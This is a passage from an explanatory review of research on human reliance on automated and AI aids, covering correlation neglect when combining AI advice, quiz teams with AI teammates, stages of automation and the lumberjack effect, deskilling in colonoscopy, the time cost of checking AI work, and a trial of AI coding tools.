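Someone who copied every machine suggestion on the last 40 mammograms would have been right 70% of the time. If the averages in the table apply to those 40, the very experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time, almost the same as copying, and the inexperienced ones about 62%. The inexperienced group did worse than copying because they rejected some good suggestions and accepted most of the bad ones.

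### Counting the same evidence twice

An operator who studies all the evidence can still give advice the wrong weight, because the machine may have used the same evidence. If a radiologist and an AI system both base their readings on the same bright spot, the system's agreement adds little to what the radiologist already knew. A radiologist who treats that agreement as an independent second opinion counts the spot twice, a mistake called correlation neglect.

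Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out what it does to a team. Their model has four parts:

1. A question has two equally likely answers. The evidence is a set of cues, each of which gives a weak and noisy indication of the right answer. The operator sees some of the cues and the machine sees some.
2. The operator's cues add up to a score ℓ_H and the machine's to a score ℓ_A. Each score is the logarithm of the odds in favour of one answer. Capability, τ, is proportional to the number of cues, and the chance of being right alone is Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ converts a distance along a bell curve into a share.
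3. The overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's cues that the operator already has.
4. An operator who neglects the overlap adds the scores as if they were independent, and decides by the sign of ℓ_H + βℓ_A. Here β is trust. It is 1 if the operator gives the machine's score full weight, and lower if the operator discounts it.

Suppose an operator has 20 cues and is right 76.0% of the time alone. The machine has ten cues and is right 69.1% of the time. Nine of its cues are among the operator's 20 (λ = 0.9), so it adds one new cue. An operator who counted each of the 21 cues once would be right 76.6% of the time. One who simply adds the two scores counts the nine shared cues twice and is right 75.3% of the time, less often than when working alone, because the double counting reduces accuracy more than the new cue improves it.

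An operator who allowed correctly for the overlap would never do worse than either the person or the machine alone. With correlation neglect, there are three possible outcomes. The unaided person does best if

λ > 1 − β/2 and τ_A < τ_H(β + 2λ − 2)/β

that is, if the overlap is high and the machine is weak. As the machine improves, the team becomes the best of the three. Beyond a second, higher threshold, the machine alone does best, because the operator's double counting now spoils a good answer. For an operator who is right 76% of the time alone, the model gives these boundaries:

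| Overlap (λ) | Trust (β) | Person alone is best if machine accuracy is | Team is best if machine accuracy is | Machine alone is best if its accuracy is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | never | up to 81.6% | above 81.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | never | up to 80.0% | above 80.0% |
| 0.9 | 1 | below 73.6% | 73.6% to 76.8% | above 76.8% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | below 70.8% | 70.8% to 76.6% | above 76.6% |

The more evidence the operator and machine share, the narrower the range of machine ability in which the team does better than either alone, and the range shrinks from both ends. When the operator trusts the machine less, a weak machine is less likely to do harm because the operator gives the repeated evidence less weight, but a strong machine also outperforms the team at a lower level of ability. Full trust is therefore not always the right target for an operator who double-counts shared evidence.

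A more accurate machine can make the team less accurate. With an overlap of 0.9 and full trust, raising the machine's accuracy from 59% to 65% lowers the team's from 75.4% to 75.1%, because the operator double-counts more of the evidence they already had.

These effects are small. In this model, double counting lowers accuracy by at most about 1.4 points for an operator with a β of 1 and about 3.5 points for one with a β of 2, so it could not have caused losses as large as the drone pilots'. Correlation neglect may explain why redundant advice fails to help or does slight harm, but large losses must have another cause, such as operators who stop looking.

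### What the data showed

Kong and colleagues applied the model to ChatBench, a set of experiments in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The workers answered alone and stated their confidence, then saw a response from one of two language models and gave a final answer. The analysis used 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, whose accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with help.

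Neither language model made the workers worse. GPT-4o alone did best, at 88.4% correct, compared with 85.1% for the team. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, the team scored 79.5% and Llama alone 78.7%, a difference too small to show which was better. Both language models date from 2024, and current systems are much stronger, so the model predicts that the machine alone would now usually do best on questions like these.

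The workers gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved (β = 0.285). At that weight, advice could do harm only if the overlap were above about 0.86. Kong and colleagues' main estimates of the overlap are 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. A second method reverses the order, giving 0.48 and 0.37, but these are still far too low for harm. The data therefore don't test the claim that redundant advice makes people worse. They do rule out the possibility that workers ignore the overlap entirely, but they don't show how far workers allow for it. On a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully), one method gives 0.32 and the other 1.

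Kong and colleagues then simulated what would have happened if workers had calibrated their trust. When a worker and the AI disagreed, a rule chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question over repeated attempts. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in about 92% of disagreements, while the real workers chose it in 70%, and accuracy rose by 2.6 percentage points to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

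The result for Llama favours the workers. The rule was based on how often the AI got each question right, which no worker could have known. But the workers could read the response and judge its reasoning, and Kong and colleagues suggest that with Llama, the weaker AI, this was more useful than knowing its accuracy. Telling workers to trust the AI more would have helped those using GPT-4o but could have made those using Llama perform worse.

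### Quiz players and their AI teammates

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players in nine teams, who competed with AI systems built on several language models. In one part of the game, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer. The first answers were right 42.8% of the time, and those of a randomly chosen AI were right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, slightly more than the 77.6% from always picking the better of the two AI answers.

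Overall, teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in only 3.9%. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, teams failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. When both AI systems gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their correct answers more than 10% of the time.

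This looks like what correlation neglect would produce, since a team and an AI can easily be misled by the same clue. But trusting agreement may not be a mistake in general. When players said they were following agreement between the AI systems, they were always right. Agreement is good evidence on most questions, and players may have no way to tell when it comes from a shared error. The confidence scores were little help, as players who chose an answer by its score were right 52.3% of the time.

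In the other part of the game, the AI systems acted as agents that could answer on their own, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Teams could silence an AI for the rest of the game. One system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence to a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the team silenced the system at once.

Gor and colleagues compared when teams silenced their AI systems with the best possible timing for someone who knew every future answer. They found that 73% of the decisions came too late, 18% too early and 9% at the right moment. The early decisions were further off, by almost ten questions on average. Even so, eight of the nine teams gained points by silencing their systems.

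### How far people adjust

In many of these results, people adjusted to the machine in the right direction. Over the tournament, the quiz players went from 27.1% to 75.0% correct when choosing between AI systems that disagreed. In Schuler's own experiments, participants adjusted their responses to alarms and to silences separately, as the quality of each warranted, and moved towards the best strategy Schuler could calculate. They also accepted some mistakes in detecting threats so that they could give more attention to the tracking task, which someone who scored only the detections would have called over-dependence.

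*The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* (2008) provides evidence that experience and information about agents' reliability both help. Sixty operators each worked with two software agents to detect and respond to battlefield threats over six ten-minute scenarios. Experienced operators accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations than inexperienced ones. Knowing how reliable the agents were also affected how well the teams did and how operators corrected bad recommendations. Experience helped in the mammography results too, though considerable error remained.

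Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic, concluding that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not remove complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The two views are compatible if experience reduces the problem without removing it. Expertise in the task also differs from practice with the machine. An experienced radiologist knows what a suspicious image looks like and so has grounds to reject a wrong rating, while someone who has spent many hours with a good aid has mainly learned that it is usually right.

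The kind of information operators get about an aid may also matter. From an overall reliability figure, they can judge how much weight to give the aid on average, but not which of its outputs are wrong. Such figures made little difference in Schuler's experiments. The 2008 paper attributes the benefit it found to giving operators some basis, even a minimal one, for understanding when to trust a recommendation. With that knowledge, an operator can reject more bad advice without also rejecting more good advice.

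Operators also need time and feedback to adjust how much they rely on an aid. In a 2023 experiment by Hutchinson and colleagues, which Schuler reviews, participants at first used an aid too little and were slow to change, whether it was 60% or 90% reliable. A radiologist may wait months to learn whether an answer was right, or never learn, and so gets far less feedback than a quiz player, who finds out within moments.

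### Deciding before seeing the advice

A common remedy is to make operators record their own answer before they see the machine's, so that the advice can't replace their own search. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and other measures that make people think before accepting advice, such as a delay. The measures reduced over-dependence compared with showing the AI's answer and an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

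Committing to an answer can also make people reject good advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who gave a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. If deciding first reduces acceptance of good and bad advice by the same proportion, then by the break-even formula a harmful aid does less harm and a useful one helps less, but neither effect changes direction.

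The newer studies with language models are consistent with this. The ChatBench workers in Kong and colleagues' analysis and the quiz teams all answered before seeing the AI's advice. The workers gave the AI far too little weight, and the teams rejected good answers more often than they accepted bad ones. Neither analysis includes a comparison group that saw the advice first, so answering first may not be the reason.

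Deciding before seeing the machine's answer doesn't prevent double counting, because the operator still has to combine two answers that may rest on the same evidence. It may even make the problem worse if the operator's first answer is wrong and the machine confirms it, as happened to the quiz teams.

The remedy also requires operators to do the whole task themselves every time, so the machine can't save them any work. This would defeat the purpose of an alarm meant to let people look elsewhere. The remedy suits decisions such as diagnoses, where a mistake could do serious harm and there is time to think. Elsewhere, an employer could ask operators to answer before seeing the machine's answer on a random sample of cases. That would give an estimate of how well they perform unaided, which most workplaces don't have, and could reveal an unnoticed decline in the machine's performance.

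## Whether the machine informs, advises or acts

Operators can commit to an answer before seeing the machine's answer only if they still have a judgment to make. When an alarm sounds, the operator must still work out what is wrong and what to do about it, while an operator using an autopilot has almost nothing to decide until it fails. The harm a mistake does may therefore depend on how much of the task the machine has taken over.

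### Four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) sorted automation by the stage of human thinking it supports: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. *The Effects of Increasing Degree of Unreliable Automation on Older Adults' Performance* (Textor, 2020) describes an imaginary night-vision system for cars that brightens the picture of a dark road and highlights a deer in it. The example extends to all four stages.

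| Stage | What the car does | What the driver must do if the car is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Shows a brightened picture of the road | Look at the road itself |
| Analysing it | Marks a shape as a deer | Recognise that the shape is something else |
| Choosing an action | Tells the driver to brake | Work out that braking is wrong, and choose another action |
| Carrying it out | Brakes | Notice the braking and override it in time |

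In the first three stages the car is an aid, and in the last it is an agent.

A machine can also do more or less within a stage. When choosing an action, it might list several options, recommend one, or carry one out unless the operator objects. The degree of automation rises when the machine works at a later stage or does more within a stage. These two rules put many machines in order, but without a unit of measurement they cannot rank a machine that does all of the analysis and nothing else against one that does a little analysis and suggests a few actions.

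The argument for optional help depends on people being able to ignore the machine, which gets harder further down the table. A driver who looks at a badly marked shape wastes only a glance. If the car brakes for a plastic bag, the car behind may be too close by the time the driver realises the mistake.

### Experiments that vary the stage

A machine that advises can do more harm than one that informs, even if both are wrong equally often. Crocoll and Coury (1990) gave people an air-defence task in which they identified aircraft with imperfect help. Some people received information about an aircraft's status and others received a recommendation. Both kinds of help worked about equally well when correct, but wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong status information. This comparison does not show that either kind of help made people perform worse than they would have unaided.

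An experiment on aircraft icing does show that. Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back, are different problems, so a pilot has to work out which one the aircraft has before responding. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, put 27 commercial pilots through 20 simulated landing approaches each. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display showing where the ice was, and nine had a command display recommending what to do. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report that eight of the approaches involved wing ice, eight tailplane ice and four no ice, and that the aids were right 70% of the time.

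Pilots with either display handled the icing better than the unaided group when the display was right, and worse when it was wrong. Wrong information did the most harm when it came from the command display or when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

Bragg and colleagues give figures for one result, how often the aircraft stalled (its wings or tailplane lost lift). The rate was 30% without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. If those rates held for all approaches, pilots using a 70% reliable aid would stall on 39% of them (0.70 × 18.08 + 0.30 × 88.89), so they would do worse with the aid than without it. The aid would have to be about 83% reliable for the two stall rates to be equal. These estimates are rough because Bragg and colleagues do not say which display the stall rates describe, and the 88.89% may come from very few flights, since it is exactly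 what eight stalls in nine would give.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) made the comparison in a simulated command post, where 18 people decided how to match friendly units with enemy targets. One aid organised the relevant information, and three others recommended decisions in different ways. People decided faster with correct automation than without help. At the higher of the two reliability levels tested, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy more than wrong information did, while at the lower level both kinds of mistake reduced it. As in the air-defence task, the clearest evidence for informing over advising therefore comes from comparing advice with an information display, not with unaided performance.

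The stage mattered more with the better machine, possibly because people check a machine less when it is usually right, and a recommendation is easier to accept without checking than facts from which the operator still has to draw a conclusion.

Textor tested younger and older adults on a taxi-dispatching task with three degrees of automation, one that analysed information and two that helped with the decision. Both groups made worse decisions when the automation was wrong than when it was right, but only under low workload. The Illinois drone pilots had shown nearly the reverse, missing failures only when they were busy. Because Textor compared wrong help with correct help, the worse decisions don't by themselves show that people would have done better without help.

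### A cue for where to look and a cue for whether to fire

Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman (2002) tested two stages in one task. Twenty-four people searched displays for a target among 10, 20 or 30 distractors. A location cue pointed to where the target might be. In some conditions the machine also gave a "fire/no fire" cue, which recommended what to do. The cues were right 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

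The location cue helped at every level of reliability, even 50%. Adding the fire/no fire cue lowered accuracy compared with the location cue alone, and the drop was largest at 50%. This does not show that accuracy fell below the unaided baseline.

A simple model of search shows how a location cue can be wrong half the time and still help. Suppose a person inspects items one by one in random order until the target turns up. With D distractors, this takes (D + 2)/2 inspections on average. If the person looks first at the place the cue marks, and the cue is right in a share r of cases, the average is

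1 + (1 − r)(D + 1)/2

With 30 distractors, a cue that is right half the time cuts the average number of inspections from 16 to 8.75. When the cue is wrong, the person wastes one look and keeps searching.

A wrong fire/no fire recommendation is harder to dismiss because the operator can't tell at a glance from the display that it is wrong. By the break-even formula, an operator who is right 90% of the time could benefit from a 50% reliable recommendation in only 5% of cases and could be misled by it in 45%.

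Another reason not to attribute the whole difference to the stage is that the two cues had the same reliability but were not equally useful. With 30 distractors, a random guess at the location would be right about once in 31 tries, so a location cue that is right half the time provides a lot of information. A random choice between firing and not firing is right half the time if both answers are equally common, so a fire/no-fire cue with 50% reliability provides none.

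The icing experiment is a fairer test in this respect because its two displays provided much the same information. A pilot who knows which surface has iced up can in principle work out the right response. The command display still did more harm when it was wrong.

### More help on good days, more harm on bad ones

These experiments compared a few machines at a time, but in 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two co-authors pooled 18 studies that had each compared at least two degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) summarise the result as a trade-off in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. A higher degree of automation improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes performance worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

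For each study, the 2014 analysis ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with manual work lowest, and compared that order with the order of the results. It measured the agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Result | Studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
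| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Operators' ratings of their workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The workload result falls short of statistical significance, and the individual studies disagreed, with two finding that more automation clearly raised workload.

The trade-off looked much steeper in six studies that compared machines that analyse information with machines that choose an action. In these studies, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. But the −0.90 appears to rest on only two of the six studies, from overlapping teams of researchers. Two such studies are little evidence for a sharp boundary, or for the rule many designers would draw from it, that the machine may inform but the person should choose. The result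 does fit what happened to the icing pilots.

The analysis also gives only the direction of the trade-off. It ranked conditions by whether they differed significantly, which discards how far apart they were. A buyer needs the sizes. Let f be the share of cases in which the machine fails, g the gain over the unaided baseline when it works, and c the loss when it fails. The machine helps on average if

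(1 − f)g > fc

The same reasoning applies to a choice between two machines. Suppose a command display prevents one more stall than a status display in every 100 approaches where both are right, and causes ten more in every 100 where both are wrong. The command display is the better choice if the machines are wrong less than one time in 11. More automation can therefore be the right decision even if it makes failures worse, provided failures are rare and the average outcome is what matters. A good average is a weak justification if a single stall could kill everyone on board.

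### Losing track of the situation

One explanation for why more automation makes a failure harder to handle is that operators lose situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. An operator who chooses each action has to keep track of these things, but one who approves the machine's choices can get through a shift without doing so. That operator then has to work out what is going on after something has already gone wrong.

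How much this matters depends on the task. In Textor's example, someone whose dictation software fails can go back to typing, but a driver whose lane-keeping system fails has to work out the car's speed, its position and any nearby hazards before taking over safely. In slides prepared for NASA in 2021, Wickens says the harm is greatest at the first failure.

The evidence that automation harms performance by reducing people's awareness is weaker than the theory's popularity suggests. Of the 11 studies in the 2014 analysis that measured awareness, five found that it fell as automation increased, four found no effect and two found that it rose. The researchers also counted some mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness. People can follow wrong advice for other reasons, including complacency, so those mistakes are not independent evidence of why performance fell.

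### Losing practice

An operator can recover lost awareness in minutes if there is time, but lost skill takes longer to rebuild, and the operator may not know it is gone.

The most discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to mark suspected growths on the video. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced the system and in the three months after.

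Before doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without it. The drop of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. They found one in 25.3% of the examinations they did with the AI in that later period.

These figures make it hard to choose an unaided baseline. With AI, the doctors seem to do about three points better than they did without it in the same months, but about three points worse than they did before it arrived. Either difference could be due to chance. But if the fall in unaided skill is real, an employer who tests a machine against today's unaided staff may credit it with a gain that only offsets a loss it caused.

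The study can't establish that AI caused the fall. The patients before and after were different people, and the study had no group of centres without AI to show whether detection was falling anyway. Three months is also a short time for doctors who have done thousands of examinations to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's marks and searched less carefully without them. That habit might disappear faster than a lost skill would return.

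The AI only analysed the picture, and the doctor still steered the camera and decided what to remove. If this aid made the doctors worse at searching, then leaving the choice of action to people does not guarantee that they will keep the skills needed at earlier stages.

### The dispute over nuclear control rooms

Most studies in the 2014 analysis used students, who had learned the task for the experiment. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) looked for the trade-off among licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with a computerised procedure system set to one of three degrees of automation.

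Jamieson and Skraaning found that awareness of the situation rose with the degree of automation, contrary to the expected pattern. They found none of the predicted effects on workload or on how well crews handled a failure, and concluded that the lumberjack effect has little to offer designers of complex systems. They had already expressed scepticism in an earlier response, which contrasted an approach built on twenty years of realistic simulator studies with relying mainly on models "of questionable predictive value".

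Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, mainly because of what failed. In the simulator, a valve in the plant's pressure-relief system failed to close, while the computerised procedures seem to have kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or gives wrong advice. A crew with a good procedure system might well deal with a stuck valve better than a crew without one.

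They also doubted the measure of awareness, which tested whether operators knew which readings were important at a given moment, not what the readings were. Someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The crews' ratings of losing touch with the process did get worse with more automation, as the lumberjack effect predicts, but Jamieson and Skraaning had given these ratings little weight because performance showed no such effect.

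With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference in how they handled the failure. It also did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare how crews performed in normal operation with how they performed during the failure.

A small sample could hide a harmful effect on performance, but it is a poor explanation for the rise in awareness that the researchers detected. Doubts about the awareness measure matter more for that result. Without a routine measure, the study cannot test the whole trade-off, but it could still have found the harmful half. The objection about the valve is the hardest to answer, because it applies regardless of how many crews take part or what the researchers measure.

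In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered all five criticisms and stood by their conclusion. The debate has continued since, much of it about what should count as a failure of automation. Wickens and colleagues accept that their 2014 analysis included few studies of real operators in complex settings, and that it is not yet known whether the effect extends to such work.

Another study of complex control work, *Impact of Automation* by Balfe and colleagues, is more encouraging about automation. Operators reported less workload as automation increased, in both normal and disrupted periods, and performance differed least between operators when automation was at its highest level. Balfe and colleagues also suggest that a middle level could bring much of the benefit at lower cost. But the automation may not have failed during the disrupted periods, so the objection about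 the valve may apply here too.

### Three kinds of failure

Distinguishing three meanings of "failure" eases much of the disagreement. The machine can give a wrong output, stop working, or keep working while something else breaks.

The case for harm is strongest when the machine's output is wrong, as it was for the icing pilots. When the machine stops, the laboratory evidence suggests that people recover less well after more automation, but the effect is moderate and researchers have barely tested it with professionals. When the machine keeps working and the plant breaks, the nuclear experiment showed no sign that more automation hurts performance, though it was small.

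An employer should therefore ask which of these is most likely, and how much time the operator will have, before choosing between a status display and a command display. Bragg and colleagues suggest a command display for emergencies such as a stall, where an immediate response may be worth the risk of sometimes making the wrong one. They prefer a status display when there is more time or a wrong action would be very serious.

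Generative AI does not fit neatly into either category. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that it automates all four stages at once, and that nobody yet knows whether effects found in trained operators on bounded tasks will persist, grow or change among its users. A person who asks it for a finished report may get the search, analysis, recommendation and text together, with no natural point to stop and check. When the report is wrong, the system has usually not stopped working, so the icing pilots, whose display kept giving instructions after it had gone wrong, are probably a closer precedent than operators whose automation shut down.

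## The cost of checking and repairing the machine's work

Checking a machine's finished report takes time even when the report is perfect. A team still gains if the machine saves more time than the checking takes.

### When checking pays

Suppose a task takes M minutes by hand. With a machine, the operator first spends C minutes checking its version. In a share r of cases the machine is right and the task is finished. Otherwise the operator spends D minutes undoing the machine's work and then M minutes doing the task by hand. Help saves time only if

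C + (1 − r)(M + D) < M

which is the same as

r > (C + D)/(M + D)

For a task that takes ten minutes by hand, the required reliability is:

| Minutes to check (C) | Minutes to undo (D) | Reliability needed to save time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | above 20% |
| 2 | 10 | above 60% |
| 6 | 0 | above 60% |
| 6 | 10 | above 80% |

A machine that is wrong almost four times in five can save time if the operator can quickly spot a bad result and throw it away, but it wastes a lot of time if each mistake takes ten minutes to undo. An aid's mistakes are usually easy to undo, though undoing can be much harder with an agent that has already sent a letter or edited 40 files. If checking takes as long as doing the task, even a perfect machine saves no time.

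The formula relies on three simplifying assumptions. The first is that the operator catches every mistake. In practice some get through, and the team saves time but produces lower-quality work. The second is that every minute is equally valuable, although a minute of checking matters more when other work is waiting, such as a queue of drones that need attention. The third is that the operator starts again after a mistake. If the operator can instead repair the machine's version in less than M − C minutes, help saves time even if the machine is never completely right. In the example with two minutes of checking, any repair shorter than eight minutes saves time.

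The time spent checking the machine's work does not by itself refute the argument that optional help cannot hurt. An operator who knew all four numbers would refuse the machine whenever using it would waste time, and so would lose nothing. The machine can cause a loss only if the operator misjudges the numbers or cannot refuse its help.

### An estimate for office work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, applied a similar formula to professional work. It collected tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. The professionals who supplied 220 of these tasks reported that they took an average of 404 minutes by hand. Other professionals took an average of 109 minutes to assess an AI system's version. The formula counts the AI's version as a success if an expert preferred it to a human professional's, and it assumes that a failure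 takes no work to undo.

Trying the AI first saves time only if it wins more than about 27% of comparisons (109 minutes of checking divided by 404 minutes of unaided work). GPT-4o won 12.5%, so trying it first would have raised the average time to about 464 minutes. GPT-5 won 39%, which would have cut the average to about 360 minutes. If a failed attempt took an hour to undo, the GPT-5 average would rise to about 396 minutes, eliminating almost all of the saving.

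A person who dislikes the AI's first version can ask for another, but then has to check that one too. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated how long the work would take if people kept asking until they got a version they could use. It would take more than twice as long as doing it by hand with GPT-4o, but about 28% less time with GPT-5. Another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success, multiplied by the time a success would save, exceeds the time needed to produce and check it. If the AI succeeds too rarely to justify the first attempt, further attempts lose even more time on average.

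These figures are calculated, and nobody timed professionals working this way. They understate the saving in one respect, by treating any version that loses the comparison as useless. When experts looked again at GPT-5's losing versions, they most often called them acceptable but worse than the human's. But the calculations leave out the harm from serious mistakes, and the experts rated about 3% of the losing versions as catastrophic.

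The win rates are also out of date. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.6 Takes Lead in Agentic Real-World Knowledge Tasks* (2026) reports that, on an adapted version of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 would win about 70% of comparisons with GPT-5.2, which is newer than GPT-5. Newer models do not always do better on this work. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on a later version of the test. These results compare AI systems with one another, so they don't give a new win rate against professionals.

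A better AI reduces the time people spend redoing its work, but not necessarily the time they spend checking it. A professional who still spent 109 minutes on each check could work at most 3.7 times as fast as by hand, however good the AI became. Once the AI won more than about 73% of comparisons, checking would take more time than redoing the failures, which would give people a strong reason to check less.

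### A simulated game with a fallible partner

In the video game Space Navigator, players cannot decline the machine's help. A coloured spaceship appears at the edge of a tablet screen every two seconds, and the player draws a route with a finger to the planet of the same colour. The player earns 100 points for each ship that arrives and loses points for collisions. If the player has not drawn a route within two seconds, an agent draws a straight line to a planet. The agent doesn't check for collisions, so the player still has to watch for them.

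Hillesheim and Rusnock (2016), in *Predicting the Effects of Automation Reliability Rates on Human-Automation Team Performance*, used this game at the US Air Force Institute of Technology. They started with an earlier experiment in which 36 people played five-minute games, some without help and some with an agent that always chose the right planet. They used 108 of the games with the agent to build a computer simulation of the player, the agent and the game. The simulated scores closely matched the real ones. Hillesheim and Rusnock then made the simulated agent send some ships to the wrong planet.

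*Analysis of Human and Agent Characteristics on Human-Agent Team Performance and Trust* (Hillesheim, 2017) added more reliability levels between 90% and 100%. The table combines results from both works.

| Agent's reliability | Average team score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 7,116 |
| 95% | 6,067 |
| 92% | 5,310 |
| 91% | 4,602 |
| 90% | 4,120 |
| 80% | 2,864 |
| 70% | 1,395 |
| 50% | −1,251 |
| No agent (real players) | 5,027 |

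The perfect agent raised the score by about 2,100 points compared with people playing alone, while the 90% reliable agent lowered it by about 900. The effect changed from harmful to helpful at a reliability between 91% and 92%, far above the 70% often quoted for aids. Hillesheim and Rusnock argue that a machine that acts as a teammate may need to be more reliable than one that only advises.

Each wrong route in this simulation lowered the score by about 200 points. About 150 ships appear in five minutes, so an agent with 90% reliability draws at most about 15 wrong routes in an average game, and the score fell by almost 3,000 points. If a collision loses 100 points and an arrival earns 100, each wrong route did as much damage as a ship colliding when it should have arrived. A ship on a wrong route keeps moving until the player notices, so it can hit another ship before anyone corrects it.

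The size of the loss also depends on how the simulated players behaved. They redrew wrong routes the same way they would have redrawn right ones, and they never changed their strategy. A real player who notices that the agent is unreliable might draw more routes before it can act, or watch its routes more closely. Hillesheim and Rusnock acknowledge that their simulation leaves this out. They also checked the simulation only against games with a perfect agent, in which players had no wrong routes to respond to.

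### How real players coped

Hillesheim then adapted the simulation to test imperfect agents on 48 people. Each person played four training games with a perfect agent, then 12 scored games grouped into six pairs. The agent was perfect in the first and last pairs. In the four middle pairs, its reliability was 95%, 90%, 80% and 70%, in random order, and players did not know which level they had.

| Agent's reliability | Average score, real players | Average score, simulated players |
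|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6,435 | 6,202 |
| 95% | 6,436 | 5,842 |
| 90% | 6,184 | 5,273 |
| 80% | 5,717 | 4,049 |
| 70% | 5,406 | 2,943 |

When the agent was unreliable, real players did far better than the simulation predicted, even compared with the higher of the thesis's two sets of simulated scores. Reducing the agent's reliability from 100% to 70% lowered real players' scores by 16% and simulated players' scores by 53%. At 95% reliability, real players' scores did not fall. Hillesheim suggests that people can take over a small part of the agent's work before the team's score suffers.

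The experiment can't confirm that an unreliable agent makes people do worse than they would alone, because the thesis describes no games without an agent. The 5,027 points from the earlier experiment are not a suitable baseline, because the new games lasted four minutes instead of five, the players were different and about ten years younger on average, and the agent drew its routes as soon as ships appeared. The agent's errors also began only after 40 seconds, so an agent labelled 70% reliable was right about 75% of the time over the whole game.

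A rough adjustment for game length suggests that even the worst agent may not have lowered scores. Real players with a perfect agent averaged 6,435 points in the shorter games, or 90% of the 7,116 in the longer ones. If unaided scores fell in the same proportion, people playing alone would have averaged about 4,550 in the shorter games, well below the 5,406 they scored with the worst agent. This evidence is weak because the experiments differed in many other ways, but it makes a crossover at 91% hard to accept for real players.

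The simulation's results also depended on the set-up. With a 90% agent, simulated players scored over 1,000 points more in four minutes than in five. Because the crossover depends on such details, it is a poor guide for designing a different system.

Players also underestimated the agent's reliability, which averaged 89% over the experiment. On average, they rated it at about 53%. One possible reason is that the researchers counted a route as correct if it led to the right planet, even if the ship collided on the way. Players may have seen those routes as mistakes. An operator who thinks the machine is wrong half the time will probably check it more than its reliability warrants, so the effort spent on checking depends partly on what the operator believes about the machine.

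### Software developers who could ignore the AI

Unlike the players, software developers can usually decide whether to use an AI tool. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial of how such tools affect experienced developers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The 16 participants had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to.

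Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to be done either with generative AI banned or with the developer free to use any AI tools or none. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each on average. When they used AI, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and the models were mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

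This design gives a much better unaided baseline than the Space Navigator experiment, because the same people worked both with and without AI. They also described each task before learning whether they would have AI for it, so AI could not change which tasks they put forward.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still thought it had cut their time by 20%. Among outside experts, economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%.

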